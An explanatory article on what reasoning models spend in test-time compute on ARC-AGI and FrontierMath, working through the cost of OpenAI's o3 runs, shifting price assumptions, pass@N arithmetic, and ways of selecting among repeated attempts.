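# Test-time compute on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: what a solved task costs and how the cost falls

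## The benchmarks and the arithmetic of a reasoning run

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question. A developer pays for training once, before release, but pays for test-time compute with every answer. For years few people outside the industry tracked this cost, since a chatbot's short reply cost a fraction of a cent. Reasoning models cost more per answer because they write long stretches of intermediate work first, and their scores tend to rise when they write more or try again. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 set a record on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 by making as many as 1,024 attempts per puzzle, which cost thousands of dollars for each one solved or failed.

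Much of the public evidence on what reasoning runs cost comes from ARC-AGI, its two successors, and FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. The benchmarks are useful to compare because people with no training can solve ARC-AGI tasks in minutes, while FrontierMath problems take specialists hours or days.

### ARC-AGI: puzzles, harder puzzles, games

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as typically three pairs of coloured grids, with one unstated rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver works out the rule, applies it to a new grid and draws the result. For example, the first grid of each pair might show coloured blocks floating in empty space, and the second might show the same blocks resting on the bottom edge. The rule is that objects fall,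 so the solver draws the new blocks at the bottom.

Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Even a 10-by-10 grid can be coloured in 10^100 ways, so blind guessing will almost certainly fail. The rules allow two answers per test grid, so a system that makes hundreds of attempts must choose which two to submit.

Each task follows its own rule and requires only notions that small children already have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, with no need for language or schooling. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Language models without a reasoning stage improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize is the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run the tests.

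A weakness of ARC-AGI-1 was that a bigger computing budget could substitute for understanding on up to half of the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in a 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful entries used brute-force program search, which generates huge numbers of small programs until one reproduces the example pairs.

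ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, in the same format. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page, it removed from the evaluation sets every task that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest, and wrote new tasks that combine several rules. In one of them the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each object into the hole of the same shape. In others each step depends on the one before, so the solver can't place the tenth object without first placing the other nine. In May 2025 the released version of o3, at a medium setting, solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% of ARC-AGI-2.

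People also found the new tasks harder, but by much less. ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on more than 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. In that sense humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but testers solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted. Chollet and colleagues measured an average of 2.7 minutes per task. The later *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives about five minutes for ARC-AGI-2 and 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, so three to five minutes is a fair range for the harder test.

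ARC Prize scores commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 100 tasks for ARC-AGI-1 and 120 for ARC-AGI-2. It never publishes these tasks, but it has to send them to the providers' servers. Keeping tasks unpublished no longer guarantees that they are unfamiliar to a model, because the foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained recent models on great numbers of similar tasks. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours as ARC does (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that helped. A model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles needs less computation for the next one, so any fall in test-time cost may partly reflect spending that moved to training.

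ARC-AGI-3, from early 2026, replaces static puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to discover the rules, controls and goal by acting, then finish a series of levels that get harder. The foundation built 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 reserved for its competition. Human testers who finished a game took a median of 8.1 minutes.

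For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical first-time human player needed by the model's number and squares the result. In an example from ARC Prize's scoring guide, if the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% for the level and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes four levels out of five can score at most 66.7% on that game. At release, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

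Thinking does not count as an action, so a model can write a hundred pages of reasoning between two key presses without losing points. The score therefore doesn't measure test-time compute, which shows up only in the cost of the run. Because a full evaluation of a strong reasoning model could cost tens of thousands of dollars, the foundation ends a model's attempt at a level once it has used five times as many actions as the median human. The result also depends on the harness, the software that feeds the game to the model and keeps its notes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. One carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, and the other uses the provider's own tools to preserve earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

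### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote and vetted original, unpublished problems for it (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). One sample problem calls for a degree-19 polynomial with a prescribed structure. Every answer is an exact number or some other definite mathematical object, which a program checks. Reviewers rejected any problem whose answer a solver had at least a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics. The program checks only the answer, so a model gets no credit for a promising approach and loses none for an unjustified step.

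Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page places Tiers 1 to 3 between undergraduate exercises and exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student; Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days or, according to Epoch AI's description of Tier 4, weeks. Since a correction in June 2026, Tiers 1 to 3 have had 295 problems and Tier 4 has had 43, so one Tier 4 problem changes a model's score on that tier by more than two percentage points.

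During a run, the model can reason at length, run Python code, and submit a short program that returns its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, each problem has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, including both what the model reads and what it writes, and the model is forced to answer once it reaches 660,000.

Repeated runs can solve more problems than a single run. The usual measure of this is pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro ran twice on 48 Tier 4 problems and solved six each time, about 13%. Together the two runs solved eight different problems, for a pass@2 of 17%. Pass@N assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer when only some of the runs find it.

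OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it, including 28 of those 48 problems. Epoch AI holds the rest back as a check. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, so access is unlikely to explain the score.

### Tokens, effort and the cost of a solved task

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a word fragment, and providers charge by the token. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide says that this reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and that customers pay the output rate for it even though OpenAI does not show it to them. In a sample bill from the guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. If the model reaches its token limit before it finishes reasoning, the customer can pay for the reasoning and get no answer.

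OpenAI's reasoning effort setting, with levels from "none" to "xhigh", lets customers influence how long a model reasons. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode built for longer reasoning, solved it with 138,000. The extra tokens were unnecessary on that task but might have made the difference on a harder one, and customers cannot always tell in advance which tasks need them.

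The cost of a run then comes down to a product:

cost per task = attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

An attempt is one independent run of the model at the task. Since the model will fail on some tasks and the customer pays for those too, a second figure is often more telling:

cost per solved task = cost per task ÷ share of tasks solved

A hypothetical model makes 4 attempts at each of 100 tasks and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt, at $10 per million tokens. Each attempt costs $0.50, so each task costs $2 and the whole test $200. If the model solves 40 tasks, the cost per solved task is $5. If it instead makes 16 attempts at each task and solves 50, the test costs $800 and the cost per solved task is $16. The ten additional solutions cost an extra $600, or $60 each, which is twelve times the original average. The last few points of a record score usually cost the most, and the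 average cost per solved task doesn't show this.

Providers charge less for input than for output. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The difference hardly matters for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, because the puzzle is short and the reasoning is long. In a game with hundreds of turns, the model may have to reread its history at each turn, which raises the input cost. The formula's "price per token" is then an average of the input and output prices. Cost per solved task also makes a weak model look efficient if it solves only the easy tasks, cheaply, so it is a fair comparison only between systems with similar scores. On ARC-AGI-3, dividing by the score does not give the cost per solved task, because the score averages partial credits and is not the share of games solved.

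### What the price leaves out

ARC Prize's testing policy bases its cost figures on the provider's public list prices, and explicitly not on the provider's margins or raw costs. Providers rarely publish what a token costs them to produce, so ARC Prize has little alternative. But a cost figure based on prices can change even when the computation doesn't. In 2025 Chollet and colleagues put the cheaper of the two o3 runs at about $200 per task, while ARC Prize's page on the same run now says $26. The model had used 33.5 million tokens on 100 tasks, or 335,000 per task, and no list price for o3 existed yet. Those 335,000 tokens come to $201 at $600 per million, the output rate of OpenAI's older o1-pro, and to $26.80 at the $80 rate of the later o3-pro.

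Even a model with a settled price can be sold at several rates. OpenAI charges $25 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra if the customer can wait, $50 at the standard rate, and $100 in a fast mode. Some of that spread reflects real costs, because quick answers tie up more hardware, but no one outside the company knows how much. Promotions make it even harder to infer costs from prices. When a price falls, the provider may have found a way to do the same work with less computation, or it may have accepted a thinner margin, and the price list doesn't show which. The list price is the right number for someone deciding whether to buy an answer, but measuring technical progress requires other evidence as well.

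The cost of a task can also include failed calls to a model. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) presents a solver that runs on top of commercial models and cost $38.99 per task on the semi-private set, against $19.69 on the public set. The paper attributes the difference to failed calls to the providers' servers. Only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded on the public set, and the paper infers that the failure rate was at least as high on the semi-private set. That is plausible, but the two sets contain different tasks, which may also explain some of the difference.

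ARC Prize publishes these imperfect figures because a score had become hard to interpret without its cost. Developers could choose how much computation to use on each puzzle, so two results on the same test might differ in budget by a factor of a hundred or more. After the o3 result, ARC Prize required every report to include efficiency, and it chose cost as the measure because human and machine work both cost money. It also cares about efficiency because brute-force search with unlimited resources would eventually solve ARC-AGI, and ARC Prize does not regard such a search as intelligence.

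The ARC-AGI leaderboard plots score against cost per task, with a line joining each model's results at different levels of reasoning effort. It leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run, which is about $83 per task on the 120 tasks of ARC-AGI-2. It does not limit what developers may spend on training.

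## The December 2024 o3 runs and their bill

OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize presented its ARC-AGI-1 results at the same event. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Latest AI Can Cost More Than $1,000 Per Query*, the previous reasoning model, o1, had scored at most 32%, for less than $4 per task. On the 100 semi-private tasks, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI chose both attempt counts. ARC Prize calls the 6-attempt run "high-efficiency" and most press reports call it "low compute", so it is safest to identify each run by its number of attempts.

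A test of 100 tasks can yield 75.7% because some tasks have more than one test grid. On ARC-AGI-2, a solver earns the fraction of a task's test grids that it gets right, and the score is the average over tasks (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026). ARC-AGI-1 scores fit the same rule, since 75 whole tasks and two thirds of another give 75.67%. A count of "tasks solved" for these runs therefore includes some partial credit.

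### Tokens and attempts

ARC Prize published the total tokens for each run on the semi-private tasks and on 400 public ones. Dividing a run's total by the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task gives the average length of an attempt.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 |
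| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,250 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 |

On the semi-private tasks, the average attempt was the same length in both runs, within the rounding of the 5.7-billion-token total. ARC Prize also applied the same price per token to both. The cost per task therefore differed only because the number of attempts per task rose 171-fold. ARC Prize puts the difference in computation at roughly 172-fold.

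Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford University, calculated that each attempt came to about 137 pages of text, and the 1,024 attempts at one puzzle to about 43 million words, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. OpenAI must have run many of the attempts in parallel, because the average time per task rose only from 1.3 minutes to 13.8. Producing 57 million tokens in 13.8 minutes requires a rate of almost 70,000 a second, far more than a single copy of a model can manage.

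On the public tasks, however, the 1,024-attempt run used only 86 times as many tokens as the 6-attempt run, which would make its average attempt about half as long. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. OpenAI may have stopped early on tasks where the attempts already agreed, or the reported total may cover only some of the tasks. The total is almost exactly what 1,024 attempts of 46,250 tokens on each of 200 tasks would use, though that could be a coincidence. The semi-private runs are better for calculations because their token counts agree with the stated number of attempts.

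Choosing which two of the 1,024 candidate answers to submit may have added to the cost. Chollet guessed that a second model judged the attempts, but OpenAI has not described the procedure, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the token count includes any such judging.

### Four prices for the same tokens

Because o3 had no list price, ARC Prize has used the prices of three other models in turn.

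In December 2024, ARC Prize put the cost of the 6-attempt run on the public tasks at $6,677, or $60 per million tokens. *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that this was o1's output price. At this rate, the 6-attempt run on the semi-private tasks cost about $20 per task. ARC Prize gave no figure for the 1,024-attempt run because OpenAI had not settled its pricing. Journalists and other readers calculated $3,000 to $3,400 per task, and the token count gives $3,420. For the public tasks, the software developer Simon Willison multiplied the $6,677 by 172 and estimated a bill of $1,148,444. The 9.5 billion tokens in ARC Prize's table come to $570,000 at $60 per million, about half his estimate, because attempts in the larger run were shorter.

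In March 2025 OpenAI began selling o1-pro, a version of o1 that applies more computation to each answer, at $600 per million output tokens. ARC Prize switched its o3 cost estimates to that price on 24 March, which raised them all tenfold. Its co-founder Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of how much test-time compute o3 had used. Press reports then put the 1,024-attempt run at about $30,000 per task, while its token count at the new price gives $34,200. Chollet and colleagues give $200 per task for the 6-attempt run, which fits the new price, and $20,000 for the 1,024-attempt run. The second figure is only 100 times the first, which can't be right if the larger run used 170 times the tokens at the same price.

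The new price also affected which results appeared on the leaderboard. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the 1,024-attempt result had disappeared, which ARC Prize attributed to its $10,000 limit. The 6-attempt run stayed on the chart, although even that run would have cost about $20,100 in total at o1-pro's price. Ord took the limit to be $10,000 per task, which would explain why the 6-attempt run stayed.

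In December 2025 ARC Prize again changed the price it used in its estimates, to the $80 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. The estimates fell to $26 and $4,560 per task, where they remain. Microsoft (2025) listed o3-pro at the same price when it began offering the model in June 2025, and *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model* notes that OpenAI was replacing o1-pro with it.

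There was a fourth price. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 cost $40 per million output tokens. Willison (2025) recorded that the same model's price fell to $8 on 10 June. The table applies each price to the semi-private token counts.

| Price per million tokens | 6 attempts, cost per task | 1,024 attempts, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1, used from December 2024) | $20 | $3,420 |
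| $600 (o1-pro, used from March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 |
| $80 (o3-pro, used from December 2025) | $26.80 | $4,560 |
| $8 (released o3, after the June 2025 cut) | $2.68 | $456 |

The highest estimate is 75 times the lowest for the same computation. All the estimates are very slightly too high because they count even the short puzzle text at the output rate.

Neither pro price is an obvious match. ARC Prize's token totals cover all 1,024 attempts. If a pro model is expensive because it makes several attempts and charges for only one, then multiplying its price by those totals counts the repetition twice. OpenAI has not published how its pro models work, so this is only a possibility, but it would mean that $4,560 is too high. Using the released o3's price could make the estimate too low, since that model was different and probably cheaper to run. $4,560 is a reasonable middle estimate, but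 it could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction.

ARC Prize does not seem to have updated its whole table. The 6-attempt run on the public tasks is still listed at $66,772, or $167 per task, based on March 2025 pricing. At $80 per million tokens, the run's 111 million tokens cost about $8,900, or $22 per task. The table therefore makes the public tasks look six times as expensive as the semi-private ones at the same setting, when they cost a little less. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, slightly overstates the cost increase between the runs as 175-fold because it divides $4,560 by $26. Dividing by the unrounded $26.80 gives 170-fold.

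The choice of price also changed how impressive o3 looked, though its performance and token use stayed the same. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025), Ord judged that o3 probably got more out of each dollar than o1 did, though ARC Prize had never tested the two at equal cost. After the March repricing, Ord found o3 "barely above the o1 trend" and was less impressed. The December 2025 price puts o3's cost only a third above the original figure, so Ord's earlier judgment again fits the data better.

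### What each additional task cost

At the current price, the 1,024-attempt run cost $456,000 and the 6-attempt run $2,680, a difference of about $453,000. The extra attempts solved 11.8 more tasks, so each additional task cost about $38,400, while each task solved in the 6-attempt run cost $35 on average. Token counts avoid the uncertainty about price. Each additional task used about 480 million tokens, more than a thousand times the 440,000 used for each task solved with 6 attempts.

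Most of the extra money paid for attempts at puzzles that o3 could already solve. Assuming that the larger run solved everything the smaller one had, and that every task used the same number of tokens, the $453,000 divides as follows:

- about $343,000 for tasks that 6 attempts had already solved
- about $57,000 for tasks that even 1,024 attempts failed to solve
- about $53,000 for the 11.8 tasks that the extra attempts did solve

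If OpenAI had known which answers were wrong after 6 attempts and had retried only those tasks, each additional solved task would have cost about $9,300. The test gives no such feedback, but a solver could spend more on tasks where its attempts disagree.

The $38,400 figure is also an average over a wide gap, because ARC Prize published no results between 6 and 1,024 attempts. Ord argues that scores tend to rise by a roughly constant amount each time the computation doubles, at least through the middle of a benchmark's range. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 takes 7.4 doublings, so on that assumption each doubling would solve 1.6 more tasks. Doubling from 6 attempts to 12 would cost $2,680, or about $1,700 per additional task, while doubling from 512 to 1,024 would cost $228,000, or about $143,000 per additional task. Scores usually flatten as they approach 100%, so the real difference may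 be even larger.

Each additional task cost less on the public set, which ARC Prize considers easier. The extra attempts raised the public score by 8.7 points, or 34.8 tasks, for about $751,000 at the $80 rate, which is $21,600 per additional task. Much of the difference arises because attempts on these tasks were shorter. Chance also matters, since the semi-private result comes from only 100 tasks. If the larger run had solved 9 more of those tasks instead of 11.8, each would have cost about $50,000, and if it had solved 15 more, about $30,000.

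### A tuned model that never went on sale

Before the test, OpenAI trained o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 public training set, which has 400 tasks. ARC Prize accepted the result because the 100 semi-private tasks are separate and developers are free to train on the public ones. But the o1 models had no such tuning, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model itself. If tuning raised the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an untuned o3 would have needed more attempts, and so a larger bill, to reach 75.7%, or might not have reached it at all. ARC Prize had not tested an untuned version when it published the scores, and Ord pointed out that OpenAI had released no comparison that would isolate the effect of tuning.

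ARC Prize originally wrote that OpenAI trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, which is the most specific description and probably the correct one. Its later *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) refers to 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and Ord to 75% of the public test set. If OpenAI had trained the model on the 400 public evaluation tasks, its 91.5% score on them would partly reflect memorization. The semi-private scores are safer to use in either case.

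OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model from the tested version, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. The preview handled only text, while the released o3 also accepts images. OpenAI adapted the released model for chat and other products and did not train it directly on ARC-AGI, though its training data may still have included the public tasks. OpenAI said customers would not get as much test-time compute as the preview had used, and the released model scored well below the preview on the same tasks.

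In March 2025, ARC Prize promised to correct its estimates once o3 had an official price. The price OpenAI then announced was for the released model, so it did not show what the preview had cost. ARC Prize treats any result marked "preview" on its leaderboard as unofficial. Knoop said in 2025 that the foundation had kept that label on o3 because its cost was uncertain.

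## What extra attempts and longer reasoning buy

Brute force here means running a model many times on the same task and keeping one of the answers. The model picks each word partly at random, so the attempts differ, and one may succeed where the others fail. To choose which answer to submit, the system can take the most common one, run every answer through a checker (such as a set of tests for a computer program), or have a model read the attempts and score them. The 1,024-attempt o3 run must have used a method like these.

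A run that makes several attempts at a task can fail because no attempt is right or because it submits a wrong answer when one of the attempts was right. Coverage, also called pass@N, is the share of tasks with at least one right attempt. Selection means finding the right answer among the wrong ones. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) express a system's accuracy as coverage multiplied by the share of covered tasks on which the system submits a right answer. If 80 of 100 tasks have a right answer among the attempts and the system submits it on 60 of them, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Extra attempts can't lower coverage, but they also add wrong answers, which can make selection harder.

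### How coverage grows

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each independent attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of solving a problem, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and twenty give 88%. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, reaching a 50% chance takes about 0.69/p attempts, so if p is ten times smaller, it takes ten times as many.

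The chance p that a single attempt succeeds can easily be very small on long problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives a crude model in which a problem has ten steps and GPT-5 gets each step right half the time. Then p is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and it takes about 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving the problem. Raising the success rate per step to 80% raises p to 10.7% and cuts the number of attempts needed to about six.

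A benchmark mixes problems with very different values of p, the chance that one run solves the problem, so its average pass@N rises much more slowly than the formula suggests. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems then in FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3. A single run solved 29% of them, two runs together solved 35%, and all 32 together solved 46%. If every problem had p = 29%, two runs would have solved 50% and 32 runs practically all.

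| Attempts per problem | pass@N | Problems solved | Attempts per additional problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 | 3 |
| 2 | 35% | 101 | 18 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 | 45 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 | 130 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 | 330 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 | 1,160 |

The last column is the number of attempts added in each row, across all 290 problems, divided by the number of new problems they solved. The final doubling took 4,640 attempts and solved four more problems. GPT-5 had already solved the problems with a high or moderate p, and most of what remained had a p close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove more generally that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average over a benchmark falls far more slowly if enough problems have a tiny p.

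Each doubling in the table added about one percentage point less than the one before. Extending that pattern, Epoch AI expected 64 runs to add another half a point and further runs to add nothing, and guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. As a check, it drew ten problems at random from those no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its test can't tell a very small p from zero. If GPT-5 had a 1-in-100 chance per attempt on each of the ten problems, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly have produced a success. But if its chance were 1 in 1,024, as in the ten-step problem above, all 1,000 attempts would still fail 38% of the time. In practice the difference hardly matters, since a problem that needs 700 attempts is too expensive for most budgets.

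### The earlier finding that coverage grows with log N

Earlier work had been more encouraging. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from several small open models. The share of problems solved by at least one answer often grew nearly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250.

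If GPT-5 had kept gaining 5.4 points on FrontierMath with each doubling of runs, as it did with the first, it would have reached 56% after 32 runs and 100% after about 9,000. It actually reached about 46% after 32 runs.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The share of problems solved can't grow with log N forever, because it can't exceed 100%, and Brown and colleagues fitted a curve that bends. In their data, the eight Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Growth is roughly logarithmic while a model still has many problems with a small but usable p, and GPT-5 had few such problems left on FrontierMath.

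Neither curve can be extended with much confidence. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per problem don't determine pass@k for any k above n, no matter how many problems are tested. Forecasters have to assume how small p, the chance of solving a problem in one run, is on the hardest problems. Epoch AI's ceiling assumes that gains keep shrinking by a point per doubling, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a very slow curve with no ceiling would fit as well. It also mistakenly ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort instead of high, and thinks the true limit could be a few points higher.

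Epoch AI pooled the 32 GPT-5 runs with 95 others, from several developers, and found that together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Models from different companies mostly solved the same problems, and the GPT-5 runs contributed only one that no other run had solved. But OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the only model that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model did, so the new tool apparently added more than dozens of extra runs did.

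To estimate a ceiling for the whole pool, Epoch AI added one percentage point for further runs of GPT-5, six for ChatGPT Agent, and six for everything else, which gives 70%. This sum is generous because it assumes that the three groups would never solve the same new problem. The six points for ChatGPT Agent come from extending its own curve, and the six for everything else are a guess. The ceiling is also for the models of October 2025, and is of little use for judging what newer ones can solve.

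### Finding the right answer among the attempts

All the figures above assume that a correct answer can be recognized when it appears. Otherwise, extra attempts can add almost nothing. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 on MATH, a set of school competition problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but its accuracy after selection rose from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. They selected answers by majority voting and with a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Both methods stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

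*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains the gap. More attempts can raise coverage whenever the model is able to produce the right answer, but a vote over many attempts is reliable only if the right answer is also the model's most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. The vote might come out right by luck with a handful of attempts, but with 1,000 it will almost certainly be wrong, even though coverage is practically 100%.

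In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki analysed 11 independent attempts by one model at a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem he had written. The official solution has seven steps. All 11 attempts found at least part of the first two, but only one fully found the last, a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation, and only that one got the answer right. Two attempts gave the same wrong answer, zero, so a majority vote could not have chosen the correct answer, which appeared once. The model's stated confidence would not have identified it either, because the model called its correct answer a best guess and described its wrong answers in much the same terms. Naskręcki produced the analysis with an AI coding tool, so the record of which steps each attempt found is less certain than the final answers.

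When there is a cheap and reliable way to check answers, a correct attempt can almost always be picked out if one exists. Yang and colleagues had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, then compared ways of choosing among the same programs. Of the 500 combinations of model and task, 457 had at least one correct program. When the model judged its own candidates, it submitted a correct one 376 times. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests printed in the task raised this to 453 and cut the cost by 12% to 49%, because there was no judging to pay for. Much of the judge's shortfall came from cases where it returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised its total from 376 to 437.

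No such tests were available in mathematics, where judging got 186 of 292 answers right and a three-way vote got 182. That difference is well within chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less.

The same study tested whether many attempts by a cheap model can replace one by an expensive model. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with a single attempt at each. With three attempts and a judge, it solved 52 at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt at each, for $0.103 per problem. DeepSeek's three attempts therefore cost more and solved fewer problems, despite its lower price per token. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is half as much, the three attempts cost $0.088 per problem, a reasonable bargain for someone who can accept five fewer solutions.

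### Program search on ARC-AGI-1

A solver that writes its rule for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle as a computer program can run the program on the puzzle's example pairs and discard it if it fails to reproduce them. A wrong program can occasionally pass, but the solver may submit two answers, so one can be wrong. Being able to check programs this way made the benchmark a good target for search long before o3.

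The oldest method, the brute-force program search of the 2020 contest, uses no language model. A programmer writes a small library of grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring, and the computer tries combinations until one fits the examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best single entry of this type later reached 40%, twice the top score of 2020. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the program. A library of 100 operations allows a million sequences of three and ten billion sequences of five.

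In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write candidate programs instead of enumerating them blindly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model wrote 2,048 Python programs per task, which he checked against the examples. It also debugged the most promising failures. The system scored 43% on the semi-private tasks and 42% on the public ones, compared with 5% and 9% for GPT-4o answering directly. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, as Brown and colleagues had found elsewhere.

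Chollet and colleagues extended that line and estimated that a system like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, on a budget of several million dollars for 100 tasks. That is 10 billion programs in all, which would cost $10 million even at a tenth of a cent each. The estimate also assumes the line holds for almost 50,000 times as many programs as the last measured point.

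The gains from extra attempts seem to shrink as attempts accumulate. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) had several open models write 6,000 programs per task on the 400 public evaluation tasks, half of them fresh attempts and half repairs of earlier ones. The models had solved 1% to 2% of the tasks in one try, and the search raised this to between 14% and 26%, depending on the model. Further search brought diminishing returns. Retraining the models on their own search results added another 10 to 19 points, and the best system reached 52%. Stronger models also needed less search. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 20.75% of the tasks with a single program per task.

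Search did comparatively well on ARC-AGI-1 partly because most of its puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, take only one or two steps of reasoning. In the ten-step model above, each added step lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds by luck, so blind search is far less productive on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take more steps.

### Longer reasoning within one attempt

A customer can also spend more on each attempt. When p is small, pass@N is close to N × p, so a second attempt roughly doubles the chance of success. Doubling the length of a single attempt is then the better purchase if it more than doubles p. On a problem with many steps, a small gain in the reliability of each step can do that. In the ten-step example, raising it from 50% to 54% is enough.

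On the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 increased its score from 33.0% to 85.0% and its cost per task from $0.35 to $1.87. The cost per solved task roughly doubled, from $1.06 to $2.20, and each additional solved task cost about $2.90. Spending rose 5.3-fold, so the score rose by more than 20 points per doubling, while extra attempts gained o3 only about 1.6 points per doubling. The comparison favours GPT-5.5, because scores rise fastest in the middle of a benchmark's range and o3 started at 75.7%. But GPT-5 started much lower on FrontierMath, and eight times the attempts raised its pass@N only from 29% to 43%, even though pass@N counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct.

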